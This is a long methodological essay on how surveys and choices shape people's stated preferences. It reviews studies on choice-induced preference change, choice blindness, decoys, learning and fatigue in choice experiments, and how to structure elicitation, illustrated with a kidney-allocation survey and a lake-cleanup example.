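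Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that corrected for the error and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, which did not correct for it, had put the effect at 0.61. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but by less than half as much as psychologists had thought. Four studies are a small sample, but in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman reviewed the larger number of corrected experiments then available and also concluded that the effect is real.

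The effect of choosing on later preferences may not extend to easy choices that involve money. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) offered people pairs of bets in which one was plainly better, for instance because it had the same prizes and a higher chance of the larger one. Each pair included a target bet, which was the better bet for half the participants and the worse one for the others. This let the researchers decide at random who would choose the target bet, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target bet and a new one, eight times in all with different bets. Those who had earlier chosen the target bets took them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had earlier rejected them took them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of the size that Izuma and Murayama report.

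This is good evidence that choosing something does not by itself make people like it more. It is weaker evidence about difficult choices, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge. The chosen bet had no drawbacks, so people had none to play down. The result also suggests that a survey's attention check with an obviously better option will probably not affect later answers.

### Defending a choice one did not make

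In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had chosen the face they had turned down, and sometimes praised a feature, such as earrings, that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. It also occurs with taste. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which shoppers picked a favourite jam and then justified their choice after the experimenters had secretly swapped the jams.

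In a later study, Johansson et al. (2013) asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps. After a swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it as more attractive.

Chen and Risen's objection cannot explain this result. A person's first choice is evidence that she preferred the face she originally picked, so error in the ratings should make her return to it. Instead, her later choice moved towards the face she believed she had chosen. Weak preferences may still explain part of the change. People who hardly cared which face they chose are probably less likely to notice a swap, and they would often change their answer anyway. Comparing only the unnoticed swaps with ordinary pairs would therefore exaggerate the effect.

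The experiments cast more doubt on the reasons people give than on their choices. Someone may choose a face because she likes it and still be unable to say why. If she can fluently explain a choice she did not make, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to her actual choices.

### How long the changes last

Simon and colleagues asked their students to rate the job features again after the choice, and told them that both companies had moved out of state. After a week, the students' desirability ratings were no longer measurably different from their ratings before they saw the offers. In the second experiment, the score for the jobs with different locations and training fell from 1.56 to 1.01 within ten minutes, close to its original 0.84. Three of the four groups of choosers returned to their starting point within about 15 minutes, but the group that had taken the better-paid job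 with the long commute and the cubicle did not.

Simon and colleagues conclude that the shifts help people make a difficult decision and then fade, which leaves them free to decide differently next time. The weights fit this conclusion less well than the desirability ratings do. The weights on attributes that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.6 and had recovered only to 4.8 after a week. The final questions also left out the company names again, so the wording could explain part of the apparent fading.

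Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Students rated 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again a few minutes later and after two and a half to three years. After choosing between two destinations they had rated the same, they rated the chosen one higher than before on both occasions. Their ratings of rejected destinations did not fall reliably.

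Only nine of the students who had made their own choices came back for the last session. A second problem is that the error Chen and Risen describe does not fade. In the poster example, the woman's later ratings average 6 and 7 whether she gives them after five minutes or three years, so the false spread would last as long as her tastes stay the same. A lasting spread is evidence of a lasting effect only if it is larger than the spread in a suitable control group.

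In Sharot and colleagues' control group, a computer made the first choices, and the students made their own only at the end of the study, about three years after the first ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that choices made so much later may contain a different amount of error. They also point out that Sharot and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups for the immediate ratings but not for the delayed ones. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a single choice can change a preference for years.

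Older studies do not settle the question either. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two that used Brehm's original design. In one, the spread in ratings of books stayed constant for 30 minutes. In the other, ratings of jobs moved back and forth and showed no spread after 90 minutes.

Shen and Liu (2016) tested in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* whether a preference created by a decoy lasts after the decoy is removed. In their second experiment, 181 students made six choices between laptops with more memory and laptops with faster processors. About half also saw a decoy for the laptop with more memory. In the last of the six choices, 39% of this group chose that laptop, compared with 14% of the students who saw no decoy. After a five-minute word puzzle, everyone chose from the same three laptops, including a middle option. The laptop with the most memory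 was chosen by 18% of the students who had seen decoys and 6% of the others.

The decoys therefore still had some effect after five minutes, although only 22 people in total took the laptop with the most memory in the final choice. Shen and Liu put more emphasis on the finding that, among students who had chosen the laptop with more memory equally often, those who had seen decoys were less likely to take the middle option. They infer that decoys help people learn how much each attribute matters to them. But a student who picks more memory four times without a decoy probably cares more about memory than one who does so with a decoy's help, so this comparison is probably between people with different tastes. Across everyone in the two groups, similar shares chose the middle option (44% and 45%).

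Their first experiment, with six kinds of product, gives better support. Students who had earlier seen decoys chose the middle option 31% of the time, while those who had seen pairs chose it 47% of the time. That comparison includes everyone in both groups, but the students may have remembered particular products.

| Study | What people judged later | Longest delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
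| Simon and colleagues | Job features, after both offers had gone | One week | No clear change in desirability, but drawbacks still had less weight |
| Shen and Liu | A new set of similar products | About five minutes | Part of the decoy's effect |
| Sharot and colleagues | The same holiday destinations | Up to three years | Higher ratings for chosen destinations, without a clear difference from the control group |

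Much of the disagreement may arise because people judged different things. A student who rates cubicles in general, after the job offer has gone, no longer has a choice to support. Someone who sees "Thailand" again may remember having chosen it, or may have kept thinking about it. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer if people learn something about an unfamiliar attribute while deciding, or if they keep returning to the decision, as a car buyer who regrets her choice may do each time she buys petrol.

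To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people about both the attributes and the original options after several delays, with a control group at each delay. Nobody has yet done this. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to expect shifts in how people rate attributes to fade mostly within minutes or days, and to treat claims that changes last for years as unproven.

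### When to ask, and when to ask why

Researchers who want to know how people value an attribute in general should ask before showing them any options. Many surveys instead ask at the end which attributes mattered most, then check whether the answers agree with the weights fitted to the choices. Coherence shifts inflate that agreement. Someone who has just chosen a patient without criminal convictions over one with them may temporarily give convictions more weight than she did before choosing. Asking half the participants before the choices and half afterward would show the size of this effect.

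If the ratings have to come later, a 15-minute unrelated task will remove some of the shift, and a week's gap is safer. The later questions should use the same wording as the earlier ones and should not mention the options people chose. For a forecast of what people will buy in a shop, an answer given right after they compare the products is more useful, because they will pay while their favourite looks its best. For a lasting policy, it makes more sense to ask again later, since people will have to live with the decision after the favourite has lost some of its appeal.

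When people rate options, choose between them, and then rate them again, a change in their ratings is not enough to show that choosing changed their preferences. The researcher also needs a comparison group that gives both ratings before choosing. The same problem arises in any analysis that groups people by what they chose and then measures how their answers changed.

If a deadline hurries people through a survey, their answers will depend more on the first attribute they notice, so the order of the attributes should vary between participants. Each participant should see the same order on every screen so that she doesn't have to search for the information each time.

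Asking for reasons before an answer can change the answer. If a researcher asks "Why might you choose Patient A?" before asking about Patient B, query theory predicts that the order will favour A. To balance this effect, the researcher can ask half the participants about A first and the rest about B first. Telling people that they will have to justify their choices can also change what they choose. Simonson found that students who expected to be evaluated were more susceptible to decoys. Unless people will have to give reasons in the real decision, it is better to ask for reasons after collecting all the choices.

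Choice blindness is also a reason not to check answers by reading them back. If a survey has recorded the wrong patient and asks "You chose Patient B. Is that right?", some participants will agree and may even explain why. Showing the pair again without the earlier answer is a better check.

People's reasons are still useful for finding attributes that the survey left out or wording that they misunderstood. To test whether a reason influenced a choice, the researcher can change the attribute it refers to. Suppose a participant says she chose Patient A because Patient B had two convictions. The researcher can later show her the same pair with B's convictions removed. If she still chooses A, the convictions probably did not decide her choice.

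## Deciding how many choices to ask for

A single choice reveals little about how someone weighs eight attributes, so most surveys include a dozen or more choices per person. But people may decide differently by the last question than they did at the first. One common idea is that they start with complex decision models and simplify them as they make more choices. Keswani and colleagues suggest this may explain some of their results in the kidney survey, and cite *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) for the idea.

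How many questions a researcher should ask depends on why people simplify their choices as a survey goes on. If they have worked out what matters to them, their later answers are better evidence of their preferences than their early ones, but if they are tired, the survey has gone on too long.

### Four changes that look alike

Take the participant from the first kidney example, who gave a weight of +0.4 to each child, +0.1 to each year of life gained and −0.8 to each violent crime. Her answers could change in four ways during a long survey:

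- Her weights settle. At first, the weight she gives a conviction jumps between −0.4 and −1.2 from one pair to the next. Later it stays close to −0.8.
- She uses fewer attributes. She might stop considering years of life, so that this weight falls to zero.
- Her errors fall. In the logit model, all her fitted weights then grow in proportion, for instance to 0.8, 0.2 and −1.6, while her trade-offs stay the same.
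- Her attention tires. She makes more errors, which shrinks all the fitted weights, or she skips some attributes to save effort.

Her answers will become more consistent if she drops attributes, her weights settle, or her errors decrease. Only dropping attributes makes her way of deciding simpler. Even tiredness can make her answers more consistent, if she ends up considering only the number of convictions. A rise in consistency therefore doesn't show which change took place.

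### Three experiments on consistency

Hoeffler and Ariely studied how preferences become stable as people gain experience. In their first study, 84 students listened to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points students earned for hearing them. The researchers told the students that points would determine most of their pay.

The students began with 20 practice trials. One group only read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third group made choices between noises that required trade-offs, then heard the noise they chose. A fourth group also chose, but one noise in each pair was as loud and long as the other and earned fewer points, so the choice was easy. Everyone then chose from all 45 pairs of ten new noises, and afterward divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. If a student had chosen a noise over one that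 she later rated higher, the researchers counted a violation.

Violations became rarer over the 45 choices in three of the groups. Among students who had heard the noises in practice without choosing, they fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. The group that had practised on hard choices showed no reliable decline. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing hard trade-offs stabilises preferences fastest, and that the hard-choice group had less left to learn, but the groups did not differ reliably in their total number of violations. Students who had practised on easy choices expressed stronger preferences than those who had practised on hard ones but were no more consistent, so a researcher shouldn't stop asking just because a respondent sounds sure.

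The second study tested the effect of a single choice. For each of five products, such as bicycles and running shoes, 182 students saw two models. Half chose one and half only read about them. All then rated the importance of three attributes and marked a range around each rating to show how certain they were. After the researchers added a third model, the students did this again. Those who had chosen marked somewhat narrower ranges, while those who had not became more certain the second time.

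This evidence is weaker than it looks. Hoeffler and Ariely report a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) of 0.055 for the difference between the two groups, and one just under 0.05 for the difference in how much they changed. An ordinary F test gives p-values twice as large for the statistics in the article, about 0.11 and 0.10. Another weakness is that the students rated how much the attributes mattered to the average student, not to themselves.

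The third study comes closest to an ordinary survey. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens that the computer drew at random from a set of six. After each choice, they stated how much price, capacity and power mattered to them and how certain they were. At the end, they rated all six ovens. They became faster and more certain, and the share of choices that conflicted with their final ratings fell from 0.60 in the first half to 0.49 in the second.

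Someone who picked ovens at random would contradict her own ratings about two-thirds of the time, because two of the three ovens in each choice are not her favourite. The students started only slightly better than that, and in the second half about half their choices still contradicted their ratings. Some of these contradictions may come from the change of format, since people often rank options differently when choosing than when rating.

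A steady drift in taste could also explain the decline. Suppose a student never makes an error, but her taste moves steadily from the cheapest oven to the most expensive. Her first choices will contradict her final ratings and her last choices will agree with them, although her taste has not settled. Collecting ratings at the start as well as the end would help to distinguish drift from settling. If her taste drifted, her early choices should fit her early ratings as closely as her late choices fit her late ratings. If it settled, her early choices should fit both sets of ratings poorly.

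None of the three studies measured how many attributes people used. The choices in the third could hardly have shown this, because the more expensive ovens were also larger and more powerful. A student who ignored power would have chosen nearly the same ovens as one who considered all three attributes. The studies give some evidence that people become more consistent as they choose, but none that they simplify.

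### Counting attributes in the kidney survey

Keswani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their 404 participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of three to five sessions, which took about 22 minutes and were about two days apart. The researchers fitted a separate logit model to each person's answers in each session, then calculated how much each of the eight attributes contributed to the model's predictions. They summarised these contributions in a number called model entropy:

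H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₈ ln p₈)

Here p₁ is the first attribute's share of the total, ignoring whether it counts for or against a patient. If all eight attributes contribute equally, each share is 0.125 and H is 2.08. If one attribute has a share of 0.65 and the other seven have 0.05 each, the large one adds 0.28 and the small ones add 0.15 each, so H is 1.33. If a single attribute decides everything, H is zero. H is easier to interpret as exp(H), the number of equally important attributes that would produce the same entropy. This number is 8 in the first example, about 3.8 in the second and 1 in the third.

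The researchers then split people into four groups, using the medians of two measures. Response stability was how often a person gave their usual answer to six pairs that came up repeatedly. Model stability was how closely the predictions of the models from consecutive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started low and fell (r = −0.23) |
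| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started higher and fell (r = −0.19) |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Stayed fairly high (r = −0.08, not significant) |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest, and stayed high |

In the two groups with stable answers, which make up just under half of the participants, the most important attribute gained influence over time. The decline in entropy was modest, since a correlation of −0.23 means that session number accounts for about 5% of its variation. The participants whose entropy fell most clearly had relatively simple models from the start, and those with the most complex models did not simplify them. So the claim that people begin with complex models and then simplify them describes, at best, some participants.

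Even for them, there is a problem, because the researchers used the same answers to sort people into groups and to measure entropy. Someone who comes to rely on one attribute will probably give steadier answers, and is then more likely to end up in a stable group. Falling entropy in the stable groups is therefore partly a result of the sorting. The trend across all 404 people would be a fairer test.

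Dropout is another problem. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, 318 at least four and only 132 all five. If people with simple models found the task less tiring and were more likely to come back, average entropy would fall even if nobody changed. Comparing the first and fifth sessions of the 132 people who finished would avoid this, although those people may not be typical of the rest.

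Keswani and colleagues also tested how well models trained on part of a person's answers predicted the rest. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable in both respects than in the group that was stable in both. When they trained this model on a single session, its predictions for the unstable group got worse as more questions passed. This decline was significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the other. If these people had made many errors at a constant rate, the model's error rate would have been high but level. The increase suggests that some of their weights changed.

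### How falling noise can imitate simplification

If a person makes fewer errors but uses the same attributes, her model entropy should in theory stay the same, because all her weights grow in proportion and their shares don't change. In practice, the researcher has to estimate eight weights from 60 answers, so the estimates are imprecise. An attribute the person ignores will almost always get a small positive or negative weight instead of zero. Entropy is calculated from the weights' absolute values, so these estimation errors add up instead of cancelling out.

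Suppose a woman chooses only by convictions in every session, so her true entropy is always zero. On a common scale, her weight on convictions is 1 in the first session. By the fifth, she makes fewer careless errors and the spread of the random error has halved, so her weight is 2. For simplicity, suppose each of the seven attributes she ignores gets an estimated weight of 0.3 in both sessions.

| Session | Convictions | Share of convictions | Share of each ignored attribute | Estimated entropy |
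|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 32% | 9.7% | 1.95 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 49% | 7.3% | 1.69 |

Her estimated entropy falls from 1.95 to 1.69, and her most important attribute seems to gain influence, only because she has become more careful. She has used one attribute all along, but the researcher would conclude that she had simplified her model.

The same problem may partly explain why Keswani and colleagues found that people with higher entropy changed their answers to the repeated pairs more often. They suggest that complex models may contribute to unstable answers. But noisy answers also raise estimated entropy, so we would expect some correlation even if everyone used the same number of attributes.

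Researchers could check this by measuring how often people contradicted themselves within each session, since each of the six repeated pairs appeared twice per session. If contradictions did not become rarer from session to session, falling noise can't explain the drop in entropy. If they did, researchers could simulate participants who keep their first-session weights but make fewer errors, fit the usual model to the simulated answers, and see how far entropy falls. Only a larger drop among the real participants would be evidence that they stopped using some attributes.

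Keswani and colleagues discuss two other explanations, mental fatigue and preference construction. Two days should be long enough to recover from a 22-minute session, so ordinary tiredness doesn't easily explain a decline from one session to the next. People could still have grown bored with the survey and put in less effort each time they returned.

### Learning the survey instead of the trade-off

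People may also become consistent because they have learned how to answer a particular kind of question. Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, argue that this happens when people choose repeatedly from options that include a decoy. They learn how to choose in that context, but not how they trade one attribute against another, so the preference they seem to have learned is unstable when the context changes.

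For example, a student who chooses among three laptops may notice that one of them, the decoy, is always plainly worse than another. She can pick the better of those two every time without deciding how much memory is worth to her. Her answers will be perfectly consistent, but once the decoy is gone, she has to decide what memory is worth to her for the first time. The same may have happened to the students who practised on easy choices about noise, since each of their pairs also contained a plainly worse option.

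Shen and Liu concluded nearly the opposite from their laptop experiments, that decoys help people learn how much each attribute matters to them, but their evidence was mixed. To be safe, a researcher who uses repeated choices to help people settle their preferences should include real trade-offs, vary the choice sets, and then test the resulting preferences on a kind of set that people have not yet seen.

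### Sixteen choices about fish

Economists who run discrete choice experiments have studied learning and fatigue for decades, usually by comparing early answers with late ones. Their results conflict. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) mentions two studies in which people made the fewest errors in the last choices, which suggests learning, and one in which they made more errors later, which suggests fatigue. Another study gave the same questions early to some people and late to others, and found no difference.

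Campbell and colleagues thought this might be because different people change in different ways. They used a survey in which 624 adults in Ireland and Northern Ireland each made 16 choices about Lough Melvin, a lake with five rare kinds of fish. Each question offered two conservation schemes, which would save some or all of the fish in return for a one-off tax payment, and the option to do nothing and let all five die out.

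Their model divides the 16 questions into an early phase of eight, a middle phase of four and a late phase of four. It then estimates what share of people followed each of seven patterns. An estimated 66% kept the same weights and error rate throughout. The table shows how the rest differed from their own middle phase.

| What changed | Early phase only | Late phase only | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
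| Weights | 4.5% | 1.0% | 11.1% |
| Amount of error | 7.5% | 0.7% | 9.4% |

People whose weights differed in the late phase gave almost no weight to the number of species saved and more weight to the cost. They may have stopped reading about the fish. They were a minority, but allowing for all seven patterns raised the typical estimate of what people would pay to save one species, from about €25 to about €40.

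The researchers chose the phase lengths by trying many divisions and keeping the one that fitted best, and they warn against treating eight questions as a general rule for how long learning takes. Most people were stable under every division the researchers tried; the share was always between 60% and 76%.

This stability doesn't show that most people already had well-formed preferences, although Campbell and colleagues interpret it that way. In the keyboard and wine experiments, people who started from an arbitrary price went on to give prices consistent with it. Similarly, someone who has never thought about fish could settle on a rule in the first question ("save as many as I can for under €50") and apply it 15 more times, and the model would class her as stable from the start.

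The results on errors are also hard to interpret. In a simpler model that treated everyone alike, errors increased towards the end. In the model with seven patterns, the people whose error rate changed made far fewer errors in the early phase than in the middle. They may have begun with a simple rule and later tried to weigh more things, which would be the opposite of simplifying. The researchers did not track changes in decision rules and acknowledge that such changes could explain their findings.

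*Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited* (Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene, 2014), a study of forest protection in Poland, helps to explain why the literature is so mixed. It shows that the apparent size of learning and fatigue effects depends on how the model handles differences between people. A model that gives everyone the same weights has to treat differences in taste as error, so it measures changes in error poorly. In an earlier version of the paper, Czajkowski and colleagues say the problem is worse when the analysis includes too few choices per person.

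### Ignoring an attribute

Giving no weight to the fish is an example of attribute non-attendance, ignoring one or more of the shown attributes when choosing. A person may ignore an attribute because she doesn't care about it or because she wants to save effort. Her fitted weight is zero in both cases, but in the second the attribute may still be worth something to her.

*Decision heuristic or preference?* sets out the consequences for willingness to pay. Suppose that people who consider an attribute would pay £10 for it on average, that half of all respondents ignore it, and that a fifth ignore the cost. If they ignore things only to save effort, we can assume that everyone values the attribute at £10. If they ignore what they do not care about, its average weight is only half as large, and the average weight on cost is four fifths as large. The estimate is then:

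£10 × 0.5 / 0.8 = £6.25

To find out which assumption is better, the researchers surveyed managers in Britain's National Health Service about an agency that helps hospitals deal with doctors whose performance causes concern. The managers made 11 choices among support packages with five attributes: advice, help with resolving the problem locally, a clinical assessment, a behavioural assessment and cost. The analysis included 330 managers who had contacted the agency before and 113 who had not.

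Managers who knew the agency ignored more attributes than those who didn't. The model estimates that only 5% of them considered all five attributes, compared with 17% of the others. The researchers reasoned that the choices should be easier for managers who knew the agency, so these managers should have ignored fewer attributes if people do so mainly to save effort. They were also more likely to ignore advice (37% compared with 12%), which they had probably received from the agency. The two groups hardly differed on clinical assessments, which few managers in either group had experienced.

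This suggests that many of them ignored services they had found of little use. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign contact with the agency, and hospitals that call for help may differ from those that don't. But it is some of the better evidence that experience leads people to consider fewer attributes. That experience was with real services, though, and answering more survey questions won't necessarily have a similar effect.

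In another study the paper cites, German tourists chose among Danish fishing sites and explained why they had ignored certain attributes. Depending on the attribute, between 13% and 84% of those who ignored it said it was not important to them. So any single assumption about why people ignore attributes will be wrong for many of them.

### Practice and discovered preferences

Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to explain away preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. As Campbell and colleagues summarise it, preferences become stable only with practice. If so, we learn little about what people want from odd results in one-off questions, which is a reason to ask more questions.

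Some experiments support this. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that repeated practice reduced the gap between what people ask for something they own and what they would pay for it. Ian Bateman and colleagues found in 2008 that starting numbers influenced survey answers less once people had valued several things by the same method.

However, with practice people learn the rules of the market or survey as well as what they want, and the economists Jacinto Braga and Chris Starmer distinguish these two kinds of learning. A seller who asks too much for a bet because she is used to haggling may lower her price once she understands the roulette-wheel procedure, even though she knew all along what the bet was worth to her.

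Repeated markets are a stricter test of whether trading helps people discover values they already have. If it does, groups that start from different arbitrary numbers should end up with similar prices, but in Ariely and colleagues' noise auctions the groups' prices did not converge. People seem to have learned what a normal price was from the other bids in their group. The repeated markets that removed preference reversals are not good evidence of discovery either, because people learn from the harsh penalties to make their answers agree, which they can do by changing either answer.

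The hypothesis is weaker still for most surveys, because they give no feedback. The students in the first noise experiment heard the noise they had chosen, so they could find out whether they minded it. Participants in the kidney survey never learned what happened to the patients. After 300 pairs, participants may follow a firmer rule without having any more evidence about whether it is a good one.

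### How to tell settling from tiring

When respondents become faster and use fewer attributes, a researcher should find out why before deciding whether to trust their later answers. The most direct test is to give a random half of the respondents a break midway, then compare the two halves' next ten answers. If people were tired, those who rested should make fewer errors and start using the dropped attributes again, but the break should make little difference if they had settled on what matters to them. A few minutes may not be enough rest, so a pilot should also include a group that finishes on another day.

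Response times help if the researcher looks at which questions people answer quickly. Almost everyone speeds up, either because they know what they think or because they want to finish. But a person who still weighs the options should take longer over close comparisons than easy ones. If she spends four seconds on every pair, including the kind that used to take her fifteen, she has probably stopped weighing them. But she may be applying a simple rule that she believes in, so response times alone are not enough.

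The researcher can also ask about some harder pairs and leave them out of the fitted model. Suppose a participant's later choices seem to depend only on convictions. The researcher can show her two patients with no convictions, where one would gain 20 years of life and the other would gain 10 but has waited five years longer. If she answers such pairs consistently when they come up again, she still cares about years of life or waiting time and uses them to break ties. If her answers are close to random, or always favour the patient on the left, she has probably stopped paying attention to anything but convictions. Randomly composed pairs will seldom reveal tie-breaking, because the patients usually differ in convictions too.

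Finally, the researcher can ask people which attributes they ignored and why. The question should come after the last choice and offer specific answers, such as "it didn't matter to me", "I couldn't tell which was better" and "there was too much to read". People's answers are only a rough guide. In the kidney survey, the models fitted to the people with the most stable answers used few attributes, but those people rated more attributes as important. They may have overstated how much they considered, or used the other attributes only in rare cases that the models missed. A few held-out pairs on the attributes in question can help show which explanation is right.

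### Setting the number of questions

The number depends first on whose preferences the researcher wants to measure. For one person's weight on one attribute, a rough formula for the standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) is:

standard error ≈ 2 / (s × √n)

In this formula, n is the number of pairs and s is the typical difference between the two options on that attribute. The formula assumes that the attributes vary independently and that most pairs are fairly close, so the real error will usually be larger. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. Suppose the patients in a pair typically differ by 10 years of life gained, and the participant's true weight is 0.1 per year. With 16 pairs, the standard error is 0.05, so her estimated weight could be anywhere from zero to 0.2. With 60 pairs, the standard error is about 0.026, which narrows the range to between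 0.05 and 0.15.

Sixteen choices are therefore too few to estimate one person's weights on eight attributes, and 60 give only a rough picture. Sixteen per person can be plenty for estimating the average weights of a large group, because several hundred people supply thousands of answers. A researcher who needs only averages should recruit more people instead of asking each person more questions. The surveys of fish and support services, with 16 and 11 choices per person, are reasonable examples to follow when estimating averages.

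Late answers can still be useful when they are noisier, as long as the person's trade-offs have not changed. If the spread of her errors doubles, each answer carries roughly a quarter as much information about those trade-offs. The model should allow for this by letting the amount of error vary during the survey. Ignored attributes are a more serious problem because they bias the estimates. If people are tired and ignore years of life after the thirtieth question, every further answer pulls the estimated weight on years of life towards zero, and more data will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure.

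The first few answers need separate treatment. Campbell and colleagues cite several studies in which the first choice gave different results from the rest. Researchers can use two or three warm-up questions to let people get used to the format, and leave those answers out of the main analysis. The warm-up questions should involve real trade-offs, since easy ones may make people confident without teaching them anything about their preferences.

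A pilot can show how many questions people can answer before their answers get worse. It should be about twice as long as the planned survey and repeat a few pairs near the beginning, middle and end. Each person should see the pairs in a new random order, so that early and late questions are equally hard on average. The researcher can then fit the model to each block of questions and check when people start to answer repeated pairs less consistently or when the weights on minor attributes start to shrink. If this happens after about 25 questions and a break reverses it, the main survey should stop at 25 or continue on another day.

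Spreading the questions over several days also has a drawback. The kidney survey lost two thirds of its attentive participants before the end of the third session, and those who stay may decide differently from those who leave. If one sitting does not allow enough questions for eight attributes, the researcher may do better to use fewer attributes. The researcher can ask people beforehand which ones they would never consider, and use the available questions for the others.

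## Helping people form a preference before recording it

Researchers can reduce a survey's influence on people's answers by balancing the order of questions, varying the options and keeping the survey short. They can also accept that it will influence the answers and give people a careful way to work out what they want. In a 1991 article, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether there is anything to elicit. He thought the answer depends on the topic. People may have settled views on things they know well, but on unfamiliar issues they may have only a few basic values, such as a concern for wildlife, and must work out what these imply for the question.

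People may have firm opinions about an issue without having a dollar value for it. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that the dollar figures people give in surveys on public issues express attitudes rather than economic preferences. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes an experiment that supports this. People compared a death from each of 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups rated the deaths at nearly the same multiples of their standard. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as serious as the standard and the second group rated it 0.89 times as serious, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. The groups agreed on which deaths were worse, but their answers gave no usable dollar values.

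Gregory and colleagues conclude that a survey asking for such a value must be a kind of tutorial. They compare its designers to architects, and Payne and colleagues later used the same comparison for their building code.

### The steps, with an example

Gregory and colleagues object to asking for one overall figure for something with many aspects, because people then tend to consider fewer aspects than they think they do. They propose a method from decision analysis called multiattribute utility theory, in which people value each attribute separately and the analyst adds up the results. With a second response format as a check, the procedure has seven steps:

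1. State the objectives.
2. Define an attribute for each objective.
3. Show the range of each attribute.
4. Make the trade-offs explicit.
5. Ask for an answer in another format.
6. Reconcile any differences.
7. Check how easily the result changes.

Suppose a town must choose between two plans for cleaning up a polluted lake. Before mentioning either plan, a facilitator asks a resident what she wants from the lake. She wants the birds to return, she wants to swim, and she doesn't want to pay much. "Birds return" is too vague for comparing plans, so they agree to measure it by the number of breeding pairs.

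The resident also wants the factory that polluted the lake to suffer. Gregory and colleagues would leave this wish out of the valuation if the law treats blame as irrelevant to what the lake is worth. They would also keep facts apart from values by having biologists estimate how many birds each plan would bring back and asking the resident how much the birds matter to her. For a real study, they suggest drawing up the list of attributes with three to ten groups of three to seven people, ranging from environmental campaigners to the local chamber of commerce, whereas conventional surveys usually take the list from experts.

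The facilitator next shows her the worst and best results any realistic plan could produce on each attribute. These ranges must stay fixed, because "birds matter more than swimming" means little until she knows how many birds and how many days of swimming are at stake. She gives 100 points to the improvement she wants most, from no breeding pairs to 40, and scores the other improvements against it. This example uses invented figures and spreads each attribute's points evenly over its range.

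| Attribute | Worst to best | Points for the whole range | Reed plan | Beach plan | Reed minus beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding pairs | 0 to 40 | 100 | 30 | 10 | +50 |
| Swimming days a summer | 20 to 80 | 60 | 30 | 70 | −40 |
| Yearly cost per household | €80 to €0 | 80 | €50 | €30 | −20 |
| Total | | | | | −10 |

The facilitator checks that the respondent's points are consistent. If she says that one improvement is twice as good as a second, and the second is four times as good as a third, she should find the first eight times as good as the third. He also asks whether the value she places on one attribute depends on another. If she would enjoy the birds less with more swimmers around, the model can't simply add the two values and needs a term for their interaction.

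He then leaves the cost of the reed plan blank and asks what figure would make the two plans equally good. She writes €40, which agrees with her points. The reed plan would actually cost €50, so her answer implies that she prefers the beach plan. But when he asks her to choose between the two plans, she takes the reed plan.

Such conflicts are common when people trade nature against money, as with the cleaner air and the better computer. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) found this kind of reversal even though one of their choice questions was which improvement people would pay more for.

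The facilitator shows the resident both answers, without saying which is right, and asks how she reached them. She says she chose the reed plan because birds matter most to her. They do when she considers the whole range, from 0 to 40 pairs. But the reed plan would bring only 20 more pairs than the beach plan, which she values at 50 points, and she would give up 40 swimming days and €20 a year, which she values at 60 points together. Seeing this, she switches to the beach plan.

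She could reasonably have said instead that the points understate how much she cares about birds. The facilitator would then ask her to raise them and accept the implications. At 130 points for the whole range, 20 pairs would be worth €65 a year to her, so she should be willing to pay that much for them if nothing else changes. If she isn't, 130 points doesn't describe her preference either.

Last, he works out what would reverse the result. The plans tie if the birds get 120 points instead of 100, or if swimming gets 45 instead of 60. Since she could easily have said 120 or 45, he should record that she leans towards the beach plan, and that the reed plan would win if its cost fell below €40.

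Asking in a second format helps partly because different formats are prone to different errors. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* reports 22 studies in which framing, decoys and similar influences affected the prices people named less than the choices they made. The proposed reason is that people who name a price compare the option with market prices outside the survey. If that is right, asking for a price will protect less against these influences when people are valuing things nobody sells, such as breeding birds.

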